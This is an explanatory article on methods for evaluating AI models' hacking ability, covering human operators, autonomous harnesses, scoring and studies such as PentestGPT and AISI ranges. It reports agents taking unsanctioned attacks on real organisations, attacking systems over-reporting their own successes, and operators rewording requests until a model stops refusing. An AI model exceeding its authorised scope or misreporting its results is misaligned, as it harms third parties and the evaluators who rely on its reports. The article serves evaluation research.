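# Human-in-the-loop and autonomous execution in evaluations of AI hacking ability

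## How AI models are tested on hacking tasks, and where a person can enter

Evaluations of AI hacking ability measure how far an AI model can get in breaking into a computer system. Evaluators set up a machine with known weaknesses, tell a language model to attack it, and record what happens. Because a language model only produces text, a program carries out its instructions on the machine in some studies, while in others a person types them in and copies the results back. Published scores come from both arrangements, sometimes under the same name, and do not always measure the same ability.

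### Penetration tests, flags and targets

Most of these evaluations imitate a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Companies pay for such tests so that defenders can fix these weaknesses before malicious actors exploit them (Happe, 2025, *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*). The tester looks for machines and services that respond on the network, searches them for a weakness, and uses it to gain a foothold. The tester then tries to get more privileges, and perhaps to reach other machines, before writing a report.

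A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a security puzzle whose solution is a hidden string, the flag. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers on AI attack systems and found CTF material in many of the test sets. They point out that CTFs also include cryptography, forensics and logic puzzles, so a CTF score can reflect skills that a working penetration tester seldom needs. Evaluators still like the format because they can tell whether an attempt succeeded by checking whether it produced the flag.

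*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists what a tester must decide in a real penetration test, where there is no flag to find: which weaknesses are worth pursuing, how much evidence a finding needs, and whether the next step is still within the authorised scope. In a CTF, the designer has settled most of this beforehand. The more a test leaves open, the more decisions a person could make for the model.

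The target is the deliberately vulnerable machine, network or program that the model has to attack. All but two of the papers in Happe and Cito's review used a single host, usually a virtual machine or container that the evaluators could reset. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, builds larger targets called "cyber ranges", simulated networks whose weaknesses form a chain that the attacker must follow from first access to the end. The ranges it described in its 2026 trends report had no active defenders.

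Tests also differ in how much information the AI system gets about the target. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 20 tasks around publicly documented vulnerabilities and told each system which vulnerability to use. Their results therefore show how well the systems can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, but not how well they can find new ones.

### What counts as success

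The simplest way to score a task is to give one point for the correct flag and zero for anything else. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* that most benchmarks in the field work this way. They object that a system that completes every step except submitting the flag gets the same zero as one that never made a serious attempt.

When a task has no flag, evaluators look for other proof of control. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) required verified root access (full administrator rights), the contents of a named proof file, or direct evidence that the attacker's commands had run on the target, depending on the machine.

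A checklist of sub-tasks gives credit for partial progress. Each sub-task is one step on the way to compromising the target, such as finding a login page or recovering a password. For two of their three main targets Lovelace and colleagues drew up 14 steps from at least two independent walkthroughs, before they read any transcripts. A step counted only if the transcript held direct evidence of it, and they accepted other valid routes. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu and colleagues turned the same idea into a fraction:

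effective progress = milestones completed ÷ milestones in the task

A run that completes three of six milestones scores 0.5 on effective progress. This score can differ greatly from the success rate. One system in the study averaged 0.565 but finished only a quarter of its runs.

Happe and Cito note that checklists represent a break-in as a single sequence of steps, whereas real attacks branch and run in parallel. If a checklist names a particular tool, a model that gets the same result with the tool's successor may also receive no credit. Only six of the 18 prototypes Happe and Cito examined included sub-task scores.

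### One loop, five jobs

All these tests repeat one cycle. The model receives an observation, starting with the target's address and the objective. It proposes an action, such as a scan for open network ports. A person or software carries out the action, and the result (a list of ports, or an error message) becomes the model's next observation. The cycle repeats until a person or software ends the attempt, and either may judge whether it succeeded. An attempt, from the first prompt to the stopping point, is called a run. The software around the model that supplies tools, memory, limits and feedback is called the harness.

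The cycle contains five jobs: choosing the action, executing it, reporting the result, stopping the run and judging the outcome. A model, a program or a person can do each job, and studies divide the jobs among them in many different ways.

Code often plays a part in choosing what to do next, alongside the model. In the newer of the two systems that Lovelace and colleagues tested, one model session selects a task and an ordinary program checks it before it is carried out. The program initially had a bug that made it reject tasks containing phrases like "do not read the flag", because it mistook the mention of an action for a request to perform it. A person can also influence the choice without being present. The CTF benchmark Cybench has an optional mode in which the harness gives the model a prepared question at each stage, such as which files contain the account credentials. Happe and Cito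 count this as implicit guidance that alters the performance under study. Their view seems right, since the model can infer from the question that such files exist.

A person at a keyboard can execute the task, or a program can do so by sending commands to a shell, the text interface of an operating system. A model can also take part, as in the newer system just mentioned, where a second model session receives the selected task, works out the commands and runs them through its tools.

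Reporting is easy to underrate because it seems the most clerical of the five. Code can return a tool's output word for word, or a model can condense it first, as in one module of PentestGPT, an early and much-copied penetration-testing assistant. A person can also describe a screen in words. Tool output is long and mostly irrelevant, so some condensing may help, but whoever condenses it also decides what the choosing model will not see.

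Most runs end when they reach a limit on steps or time. Among the papers in Happe and Cito's review that stated a limit, it ranged from 15 to 60 steps, or from ten minutes to 48 hours. A model can also end the run by announcing that it has finished or has no further ideas. If a person can stop the run, the rule for doing so needs care, because an expert can tell a hopeless approach from a slow one. In their operator-run trials, Lovelace and colleagues ended any command after 30 minutes. The operator could end it sooner only if its output showed a sustained pattern of failure, and was not to consider whether the strategy seemed promising.

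The choice of who does the job has the most visible effect in judging. Code can compare a submitted flag with the right one. A language model can match the logs against a list of milestones, with people checking its work, as in the benchmark AutoPenBench. The attacking system can also report its own success. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu and colleagues read all 360 of their transcripts by hand to check such reports. The systems had reported 132 successes, of which the audit confirmed 69. The rest included guessed answers, routes unrelated to the assigned vulnerability, and error messages that the system had mistaken for proof.

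### Three kinds of run

The operator is the person who carries out the model's proposed actions on the target and reports the results back. In an executor-only run, the operator does only this and adds no judgement. In a human-assisted run, a person also makes choices or corrections, gives hints, or breaks the task into steps. In an autonomous run, software passes the model's actions to the target, and no person acts between start and end.

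| Job | Executor-only run | Human-assisted run | Autonomous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Model | Model and person | Model, within limits set in code |
| Executing | Operator | Operator or software | Software |
| Reporting | Operator, without comment | Operator or software, possibly with hints | Software |
| Stopping | Model, or operator under a fixed rule | Model, software or person | Model or software |
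| Judging | Model, code or person | Model, code or person | Model, code or person |

The last row is the same throughout because judging can wait until the run is over. Reading the transcript afterward gives the model no help, so the 69 successes audited by people include autonomous ones. But an expert who tells the model "that is not the real flag, keep looking" during the run would change the run.

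An intervention is anything a person does during a run that changes what the model sees or what happens to the target. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu and colleagues sort interventions into six types: approving a proposed action, steering the next step, asking for information or a check, correcting an error, supplying information, and restricting or stopping execution. Most of these clearly make a run human-assisted, but approval is harder to classify. A person who approves every proposal changes little except the timing. Once they refuse one, they have blocked a course of action the model would have taken, and from then on they are helping to choose what it does.

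The phrase "human in the loop" is used for both executor-only and human-assisted runs, which causes much confusion. Lovelace and colleagues apply it to their older system, in which the operator may not select actions, correct the model or change the plan. He and colleagues use it for one mode of CTFAgent, a system that solves CTF challenges. On 89 problems, CTFAgent ranked above the 88th percentile of more than ten thousand human teams when fully autonomous, and reached the 94th with a human in the loop. CTFAgent can already run its own commands, so the person in the second mode presumably contributed something other than typing.

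An executor-only score estimates how well the model can plan when a person reliably carries out its steps. A human-assisted score measures the model and the person together, so a more skilled person will raise it even if the model is unchanged. He and colleagues warn that mixing human-assisted and autonomous results makes comparison between systems unreliable. Putting executor-only and human-assisted results under one label causes a similar problem that is harder to spot. The name of the software is not enough to tell them apart, since PentestGPT lets its user edit the plan by hand and can therefore produce either kind of run.

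### Why use an operator at all

In 2023, researchers put a person between the model and the target mostly for a practical reason. The models they wanted to test were available through chat websites, where a model could write a command but not run it. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this reason in *PENTESTGPT*. Function calling, which lets a model issue a structured request that the surrounding program then runs, spread during 2024 and removed this obstacle for most command-line work.

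Using a model through a chat window required a human operator, but researchers could do without one by writing code to connect the model to the target machine. Happe and colleagues published a working autonomous prototype in July 2023, a month before PentestGPT appeared. It connected a language model directly to a vulnerable Linux machine and tried to gain administrator rights there.

The remaining reasons to use a human operator vary in strength. One that will probably disappear is that autonomous agents have difficulty with graphical programs. In Lovelace and colleagues' older system, the operator described what appeared on the screen when a step needed a graphical interface. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), 80% of the human testers found a serious flaw in a Windows machine that they reached through a remote-control screen,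 while the agent, ARTEMIS, struggled with the graphical interaction. That result is a year old, and the researchers expected better computer-use agents to ease the problem. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) already describes a system that operates web applications through an automated browser.

Other systems are hard to connect to a model because of how they are built or the rules around them. In the survey for *Beyond Automation*, a third of the 159 respondents who used language models in penetration testing named data and compliance limits as a constraint on using them more, and some named access to the execution environment. An operator can get around the access problem by typing commands into systems that a harness can't reach. The data problem is harder to solve, because if output may not leave the building, a person may not copy it out either. An operator can remove the sensitive parts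 first, but is then deciding what the model sees.

A person can also be involved to approve what the AI does. Yu and colleagues asked all 167 respondents in that survey to suppose that AI systems could complete the whole technical job alone, and 85% said they would still keep a person involved. The most common reasons were controlling risk and safety boundaries (65.5% of those who would keep someone) and verifying results (53.5%). These are good reasons on a live company network, but they matter less in an evaluation, where the target is a disposable machine that nobody depends on, unless the evaluation is meant to reproduce working conditions.

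Some evaluations also use a human operator to stay consistent with earlier work. In 2026, Yu, Li and colleagues used one for PentestGPT because its original protocol calls for one, although seven of the nine systems they catalogued run without an operator.

By late 2026, frontier models (the most capable models from the leading developers) are usually tested in autonomous runs. AISI's cyber ranges measure attacks that a model carries out from start to finish by itself, as does its Zero Energy test, reported in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

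## When a person carries out the model's instructions

The executor-only protocol that later studies copied and amended comes from a 2023 experiment. Before building PentestGPT, Deng and colleagues tested how far three ordinary chat models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, could get in a penetration test if a person carried out their instructions. Newer models overtook all three long ago, but the experiment's rules for that person still matter because almost every later dispute about operators starts with one of those rules.

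### The 2023 protocol

The researchers took 13 vulnerable machines from HackTheBox and VulnHub, two platforms where people practise hacking. Seven machines were easy, four medium and two hard. They split the standard solution for each machine into sub-tasks, 182 in all, and adjusted the lists after three certified testers independently attacked the machines and wrote up their routes.

In each run, the operator carried out the model's instructions on a separate machine and put the results into the chat until the model solved the target or got stuck. The operators restarted both machines after each run so that the next one began from the same state.

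All the operators were Offensive Security Certified Professionals. According to the 2024 version of the paper, they were told to type what the model proposed without changing anything, even when they saw a clear error, and to report the outcome without comment.

The researchers hired experts because an expert would understand the model's instructions and carry them out precisely. The experts were not allowed to think for themselves. In the published example, GPT-4 suggests visiting a website and checking it for comments, hidden fields and other leaks. A beginner might do that badly, and the failure would be attributed to the model. An expert will do it well, but partly because they already know what a leak looks like, and it is hard to see how they could ignore that knowledge.

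Each model had five runs at each machine, 195 runs in total, and got credit for a sub-task if it completed that sub-task in any of the five. GPT-4 broke into five of the 13 machines (four easy, one medium) and completed 95 of the 182 sub-tasks, or 52%. Bard broke into two machines and completed 50 sub-tasks, and GPT-3.5 broke into one and completed 42. When the researchers put GPT-4 inside PentestGPT, which keeps a written plan of the attack and updates it after each result, it broke into eight machines.

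### Three exceptions

The same protocol let the operators depart from pure execution in three situations.

The operators asked the models to avoid tools with graphical interfaces where possible. One such tool is Burp Suite, which intercepts the traffic between a browser and a website. When a model needed a graphical tool anyway, the operator used their own expertise to carry out the instruction, then wrote a step-by-step account of what they had done and seen. If the model objected to a step, the operator repeated it. This is a weak check, because a model that cannot see the screen can object only to what the operator chose to describe.

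Images raised a similar problem, because the models could read only text. Suppose a web page shows a login form, a company logo and a photograph of an employee with a name underneath. Anyone describing that page in two sentences has to decide whether to mention the name. A penetration tester probably would, because usernames are often based on people's names.

The remaining exception covered commands that an older version of a tool would have accepted but the installed one did not. The experts judged whether such a command had once been valid, and if so adjusted it until it worked. The experiment was about penetration testing, so perhaps a model should not fail on a machine because a programmer renamed an option after the model's training ended. But the exception is hard to reconcile with the ban on correcting clear errors. False commands were the second most common cause of failure in the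 study, with 55 cases, and the experts decided whether a broken command was added to that count or fixed.

The operator also departed from the rules in small ways where no exception applied. In the published example, GPT-4 outputs instructions to check that the target responds and then to scan it for open ports. The operator pastes in the scan, but replaces the output of the first command with a remark that the machine is online. The raw output would normally include response times and a counter from which an experienced tester can often guess the operating system. GPT-4 already had the information that the target ran Linux, so the paraphrase probably did no harm, but it shows how natural it is for an operator to tidy up output.

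### Disagreement about what the operator did

Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, set out to build a public benchmark using the same method and found that it did not clearly define the extent of human involvement. They could not tell from the 2023 protocol when a task had failed, or what the operator should send the model after opening a web page. This seems a little harsh as a criticism of the general rule, since "change nothing and add no comment" is clear enough, but it is a fair criticism of the procedure, because two people could both obey the rule and still send the model different things.

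They also examined a public video in which PentestGPT's lead author uses it to break into a HackTheBox machine called Jarvis. They list three steps that the author took without any prompt from the system:

- working out that a firewall was making a tool fail
- finding the most useful part of the terminal output to pass on
- reading an exploit (code that attacks a particular weakness), then writing and running a script that used it

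The operators may well have been stricter in the study's experimental runs than in the demonstration. Isozaki and colleagues conclude only that human intelligence contributes to PentestGPT's success, and that nobody yet knows how much.

PentestGPT lets users give this kind of help. They can edit its plan and enter "user intentions", which are their own directions about what to do next. Deng and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop to supply expertise, because the models still make mistakes, but they evaluated the program in an experimental setting designed for people acting as executors of the model's instructions.

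The guide for people who wanted to rerun PentestGPT is also inconsistent about how much skill the user needs. Deng (2024), in *USENIX Security ’24 Artifact Appendix*, says that users with no expert knowledge can carry out a penetration test with the software, but lists proficient knowledge of penetration testing as essential to using it effectively. It also warns that the results are hard to reproduce, partly because users must accurately describe their "findings and thoughts", which means they do more than carry out the model's instructions. The guide's sample machine, Hackable II, was compromised in six of ten tests, but two certified testers ran them, so the result doesn't show how well a beginner would do.

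Later writers have described the operator's role in different ways. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) says PentestGPT keeps a human in the loop for critical decisions. *AutoPentest* (2025) describes a user who suggests steps and points out relevant results. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) calls the humans command executors, output validators and "strategic correctors". At least three of its writers helped to create PentestGPT. All these descriptions fit the software better than the experiment's written rules. GPT-4's 95 sub-tasks come from the chat-window experiment, where no such feature existed and the executor rule applied with its three exceptions.

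The dispute is now mostly historical for the software, because by August 2026 the program that Deng and colleagues first released in 2023 ran without a person in the loop. The older design was kept as a separate legacy version.

### Twenty-five rules

Isozaki and colleagues wrote 25 rules to address the vagueness. They applied the rules to PentestGPT running two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on 13 VulnHub machines with a total of 152 tasks. Two researchers acted as operators.

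The rules give the operator three levels of freedom, depending on the model's request. If the model gives a terminal command for anything other than gathering information, or asks to see a web page, the operator only copies, entering the command as written and returning the full output or the page's full source code. If the model says to look up an exploit online, the operator runs the search but pastes the whole description of the vulnerability without interpreting it. In all other situations, including using graphical tools such as Burp Suite and judging whether an exploit has worked, the operator may both execute and interpret.

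Even in those situations, the operator may do only what the model has asked, and nothing that requires knowledge of penetration testing. Isozaki and colleagues wanted to keep the operator's skill out of the evaluation, whereas Deng and colleagues, in 2023, had wanted operators skilled enough to follow any instruction.

The model gets five attempts at a task, or ten in the opening round of information gathering. If it still fails, the operator tells it the correct command and the outcome, and the run moves on to the next task. Isozaki and colleagues report that the 2023 study stopped at the first failed task on each machine. Continuing after a failure lets them see how a model handles the later stages of an attack, which it might otherwise never reach. However, a late success may depend on answers from the operator, so the task scores are weak evidence of end-to-end success.

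The category results add up to 52 of 152 tasks completed by GPT-4o (34%) and 65 by Llama (43%). Neither model gained full administrator rights on any machine without failing a task along the way.

The most surprising exception to the rules that limit the operator's judgement is that, when the model offers many commands as options during information gathering, the operator may choose one that will work. The operator knows which one because they have the walkthrough, which they also use to supply solutions to failed tasks. This advantage grows with the length of the list. If one of four options works, an operator without the walkthrough who tries them in turn will find it within five attempts. If one of ten works, that operator would find it within five attempts only half the time, while an operator with the walkthrough would find it at once. Information gathering accounts for 72 of the 152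 tasks, so the exception covers nearly half the benchmark.

The five-attempt limit also allows more than five exchanges with the model. A task with two sub-steps gets ten attempts. The operator can ask the model to clarify an unclear instruction or correct a small error in a command without using up an attempt. If the model refuses on safety grounds, the operator explains that the test is local and authorised and, if necessary, rewords the request until the model answers. These exchanges do not count as attempts either.

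The ban on expertise is also incomplete, because the rules treat judging whether an exploit has worked as a task that requires none. This is sometimes easy, as when the terminal shows that the current user is now the administrator. But exploits can also fail partway through, and the operator has to report how far they got. A tester might doubt that a beginner could do this reliably, and the rules have no separate procedure for hard cases.

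Isozaki and colleagues acknowledge that human participation can introduce errors and bias, however strict the rules are. In talking with other testers, they noticed that they had to set explicit rules before everyone acted the same way, which suggests that some of the 25 rules began as disagreements between operators. They also suspect that the format favoured Llama. Llama tended to give general advice, so the operators had to ask it exactly which command to run, and each such question gave it another chance to be specific. Llama finished 13 tasks ahead, but the scores don't show how much of that lead came from these questions.

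### A stricter version

The operator rules that Lovelace and colleagues used in 2026 are shorter and give the operator less discretion. They banned selecting, correcting and replanning, and required the operator to return the full output of every command, including errors. PentestGPT's own parsing session then did any condensing. When the operator stopped a command under the timeout rule, they returned everything it had printed and explained why they had stopped it.

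These rules make no exception for outdated commands and do not let the operator choose from a list. The main gap is graphical screens, which the operator still had to describe in words. This system completed about half the sub-tasks on the two machines it never finished, so a model can evidently make progress without extra help from the operator.

### One port scan, four operators

An invented example shows how broadly "just execute" can be interpreted. A model proposes a scan with the option `--identify` to find which ports are open on a practice machine and what software is behind them. The installed version of the scanner has renamed that option `--detect`. The machine has three open ports: 22 for remote login, 80 for a public website and 8080 for an administration page.

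| Operator | What the operator does | What the model receives next |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Types the command as written and pastes all the output | "Unknown option: --identify. Use --help to list the options." |
| Ben | Changes the option to `--detect` and pastes all the output | A list of the three ports, with the software and version on each |
| Cara | Types the command as written and describes the result | "The scan didn't work." |
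| Dev | Changes the option and passes on what looks useful | "There's an old administration page on port 8080." |

Ana's model has to read the error and look up the new option. That takes another exchange or two, and the transcript will show whether it can recover from this kind of mistake. Ben's model has already moved on, but it hasn't been told that its command was wrong, so it will probably use `--identify` again and Ben will have to fix it again.

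Cara's report is misleading even though she changed nothing. "The scan didn't work" could mean that the machine is off or that a firewall is blocking the scan, and the model may use its next few steps on a problem that doesn't exist. Dev has given his model the best lead on the machine but left out the remote login on port 22. If the administration page later yields a password, the model will have no record of a login to try it on.

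All four could sincerely say that they only executed the model's instructions. Ana follows the rules of Lovelace and colleagues. Ben uses the exception for software versions from 2023. The 25 rules partly support Cara, because they forbid summaries for commands that don't gather information, and a port scan does. Dev breaks all three protocols, though Isozaki and colleagues also saw the useful part of the output being picked out in the Jarvis video.

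### Six channels for judgement

Based on the exceptions and the example, an operator's judgement can influence a run in six places: selection, repair, summary, timing, stopping and scoring.

Selection covers any choice between actions, including the choice of what a vague instruction means. A mechanical rule can remove most of the operator's influence over these choices. Under one of the existing 25 rules, the operator takes the bottom sub-task if PentestGPT marks several as next. The position is arbitrary, but two operators who follow the rule will do the same thing. A similar rule would have worked for lists of commands.

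Repair is any change to an action on its way to the target. It is the hardest kind of intervention to detect afterwards, because the chat may hold no trace of it. The classification of interventions in *Beyond Automation* would probably miss it, because Yu and colleagues coded corrections from conversations with an agent that ran its own tools, where a correction was normally a message. An operator who changes a command while typing it may send no message. To detect repair, a study has to compare the commands the model proposed with a record of the commands the operator typed.

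Summary covers whatever the operator condenses or leaves out when reporting a result. Summarizing was practical in 2023, when a single tool could print thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and models could hold few of them. Yet when Deng and colleagues switched off the part of PentestGPT that condenses output, performance fell only slightly, because a version of GPT-4 with room for 32,000 tokens could usually take the raw text. Current models have far more room, so requiring the operator to paste everything should now cause few problems.

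Time limits matter most for slow commands, such as those that guess passwords one after another. Under the 25 rules, the operator reports failure if guessing has not worked after about five minutes. Lovelace and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. If a password takes twelve minutes to guess, the operator would therefore report failure under the first limit but success under the second. This must come up often with weaker models, since the 2023 study counted 235 needless suggestions to guess passwords in its 195 runs.

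Stopping is the decision to give up on a task or a whole run. The 25 rules let the operator move on when it seems that no correct command is coming, which requires the operator to predict what the model will do. Lovelace and colleagues define a stall more carefully, as a sustained period in which the model finds nothing new and tries no meaningfully different approach. Changing only a username, a file path, a word list or a command option does not count as different. They set no fixed number of steps and recognised stalls by reading the end of the transcript. One stalled run included about six rounds of variations on a single idea, and another included about ten. A different reader might have identified stalls differently, but the transcripts were kept, so others can check these judgements.

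Under the 25 rules, scoring affects the rest of the run, because an operator who marks a task as failed must give the model the correct command and its outcome. A strict operator therefore lowers the model's score on the current task but helps it on the next, while a lenient operator may leave it to continue with incomplete information. Scoring after the run avoids this, but the score still depends on how someone interprets the evidence. The 2023 version of the PentestGPT paper credited GPT-4 with 87 sub-tasks and the 2024 version with 95, although the number of machines solved and the totals for GPT-3.5 and Bard did not change. The increase of eight equals the difference between those two models.

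## When software carries out the model's actions

A program that carries out the model's commands runs them as written, so no operator has to decide whether to fix a broken one. If a command uses an option that no longer exists, the program runs it and returns the error, and it will do the same in every later run. Software therefore removes most of the ways an operator's judgement can affect a result. But people still write the software, set its limits and interpret its records, and those choices can also change the result.

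### What replaces the operator

In an autonomous run, the evaluators give the model a list of tools, such as a shell or a web browser, and the harness carries out each tool request the model makes. The list limits what the model can attempt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* that many weaknesses show up only in graphical interfaces or interactive web pages. A model with only a shell will have trouble reaching these, however much it knows about them.

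The commands run on an isolated machine that ideally can reach only the target. An operator would probably notice a command aimed at an address outside the test, but a harness will send it anywhere the network allows unless a rule blocks it. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* describes an AISI evaluation in which agents attacked real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no real-world harm. Cutting off the internet prevents such attacks but also stops the model from looking anything up. The operators in Isozaki and colleagues' study, by contrast, ran online searches when the model's output called for them.

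The software returns the output of each command, including errors, without anyone deciding in the moment which lines look useful. But over a long run, the output grows to more than the model can use at once, so the developers need a rule for what to keep in its context.

The harness also needs limits on turns, time or money, because without them a hopeless attack could continue indefinitely. If the target holds a flag, code checks the answer at the end.

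### How the autonomous PentestGPT works

The autonomous version of PentestGPT that Lovelace and colleagues tested in 2026 divides the work between two model roles, the Supervisor and the Executor, and an ordinary program, the controller. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The Supervisor reads a digest of the run so far. It selects one task or proposes that the run is complete. It may add one new task, but must then select it immediately.
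2. The controller checks the decision and passes the task to the Executor.
3. The Executor carries out the task with its tools and returns a result in a fixed format.
4. The controller checks the result against the record of what the tools did, and only then saves it to a database.

Each task has a target, an objective, a completion condition and a list of the tasks it depends on. It also has one of six types: discover, enumerate (list what is there in detail), test, exploit, verify or recover. Both roles start each time in a fresh session with the model's built-in memory switched off, so findings pass between tasks only through the database.

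The controller accepts an observation only if it is an exact, unbroken piece of output from a real command or tool. For example, if the Executor reports a password that no tool printed, the controller rejects it.

This rule guards against invented evidence better than against misread evidence. For example, if a command lists the accounts on a machine and one of them is "root", that line is real output and satisfies the rule, but it does not show that the attacker has root access. Of the false successes in Yu and colleagues' audit, a rule like this would probably have stopped the guessed answers, but it might well have let through the error messages that systems had mistaken for proof, because those were also real output.

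The controller also decides what each role sees. The Supervisor's digest includes the six most recent observations, any older ones that its current work depends on, and four recently closed tasks. The Executor sees its own task, the basis for it, and at most two observations from earlier attempts. An old finding can therefore be in the database but missing from the Supervisor's digest. This filtering is the software counterpart of an operator's summary, and it could lead a planner to repeat work it can no longer see. Lovelace and colleagues checked for this and found no task repeated with the same objective in any of their autonomous runs, so the filtering probably did little harm on the machines they used.

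### When the harness changes the result

While preparing their experiment, Lovelace and colleagues found two defects in the framework. One was the bug that made the controller reject tasks containing phrases such as "do not read the flag", which an operator would have understood at once. The bug also penalised the Supervisor for giving careful instructions, since a vaguer task would have passed.

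The other defect involved a memory feature that Lovelace and colleagues had added themselves. It kept notes on the parts of the target that the system had already examined, for the Supervisor to check before ordering more exploration. At first the Executor could read the notes too, and it sometimes stopped mid-task to do so. In one task, which required gaining higher privileges within a few turns, these lookups used up turns and left the Executor one step short of root. The researchers then let only the Supervisor read the notes.

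Scoring that task by its outcome would have recorded a failure to gain root. The immediate cause was an access setting combined with a turn limit, both chosen by people. It is hard to know how many published failures have a similar cause, because the researchers found this one only while checking how their new feature behaved.

A harness can also raise a score. Wang and colleagues compared Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with their own system, CheckMate, which adds a conventional planning program to language-model agents. CheckMate improved the success rate by over 20% and cut time and cost by more than half. The planner tracks which actions are possible in the current state and what each should achieve. It also lets the developers add knowledge of penetration testing that the model lacks and specify in advance how to use unfamiliar tools.

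A CheckMate run is autonomous because no person acts during it. But a specialist who writes instructions for using a tool before the run supplies much the same knowledge as one who explains the tool during it. The main difference is that the specialist writing beforehand can't see where the run gets stuck.

### Choices before the run

The prompt is the most obvious place to help or hinder a model. Lovelace and colleagues gave their model the target machine's name, operating system and network address, along with the objective, but no plan of attack. But their three main targets all have public walkthroughs, and the name could help a model recall one from its training data. Wang and colleagues instead drew 120 targets at random from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable software environments, and disguised them so that the systems would not recognise where they came from. They left out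 puzzle machines from HackTheBox, partly because solutions to those had probably entered the training data.

The choice of target also determines which abilities the test can measure. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute moved from public CTFs to its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes the institute's warning that an earlier range still had no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. A model's success on that range therefore did not show that it could have stayed hidden.

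Evaluators also choose which tools the model can use. Lovelace and colleagues banned scanners that carry out most of an assessment by themselves. Without the ban, a success might have shown only that the model could start a scanner. They allowed specialised tools once the agent had found something specific to use them on.

Lovelace and colleagues set a budget of four turns, 30 Supervisor decisions and two attempts at each task on two of their machines, and allowed 40 decisions on a third. The system finished the easiest machine in three decisions every time and averaged fewer than ten on each of the other two, so a somewhat higher or lower cap on decisions would probably have made no difference in the runs they counted.

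By contrast, the cap on decisions ended all three runs on Enigma, a longer HackTheBox target explored separately with a newer model. The runs used up their 60 decisions without getting root. More decisions might not have helped, since nearly all the tasks went on listing and testing parts of the machine, and two of the final records contained no attempt at exploitation.

AISI states a token limit for some of its headline estimates. It measures models' "time horizons", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months, "given a 2.5M token limit". With a different limit, the same models might have had longer or shorter horizons.

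### Choices after the run

Lovelace and colleagues counted a run only if the target worked as intended and the run ended because of the agent's own behaviour. They excluded runs in which the framework crashed, the target was broken or the agent hit the provider's usage limit.

They also recorded refusals as provider failures and excluded them from the statistics on reasoning ability. Anthropic's restrictions on high-risk cybersecurity work interrupted some of the early autonomous runs, until the company gave the researchers approved access through its Cyber Verification Program. The operator in Isozaki and colleagues' study dealt with a refusal in the chat itself, whereas people in the autonomous study dealt with it by changing the account's permissions, which does not appear in the transcripts of the later runs.

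Whether to exclude refused runs depends on what the score is for. Suppose a system succeeds in six of ten runs, stalls in two and is stopped by a model refusal in two. Its success rate is 75% without the refusals and 60% with them. The first figure is a better estimate of what the model can do for someone with approved access, while the second is closer to what a customer with an ordinary account would get. Readers can calculate either figure if a study reports its exclusions and the reasons for them.

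The rule that excludes a run if it reached its turn or decision limit while still making progress is harder to apply. It removes possible failures and keeps the successes, though it seems fair because the evaluators cut the run off. Someone also has to judge whether the run was making progress. In the Enigma runs, the system kept returning to the same two parts of the target, each time with a new objective and after recording new evidence. Lovelace and colleagues describe these runs as stalled, which is reasonable because none gained a foothold, but someone who gave more weight to the new evidence could have called them unfinished. They left these runs out of their main comparison, so the label did not affect its results.

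The Enigma runs also show how people can intervene during an autonomous run. Each run lasted longer than one of the provider's usage periods, so the researchers resumed it from the database in the next. This probably changed little, because every session started fresh anyway. But when one target crashed, they went back to an earlier state and continued the run on a new copy of the machine. This deleted an exploitation task that the Supervisor had already selected, and there were very few such tasks across the runs. Replacing the target during a run is an intervention even if nobody gives the model advice.

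### The Zero Energy test

AISI's Zero Energy is a much larger test of what a model can do without an operator. AISI designed it to find out whether models could discover and exploit a route through a security-reviewed company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that specialists at the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network took five months to design, build and secure.

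The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of OpenAI's Astra models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
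| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's success rate excludes a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. Counting that run as a failure would lower the rate to 92%, so the exclusion matters little here. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

A test this long needs software to carry out the model's actions. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. At least half of the twelve runs took 15.4 hours or more and none took less than 5.3, for a total of over 120 hours, so some runs must have overlapped to fit into four days. Human operators would have had to work in shifts, copying text day and night.

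Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both Astra models went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

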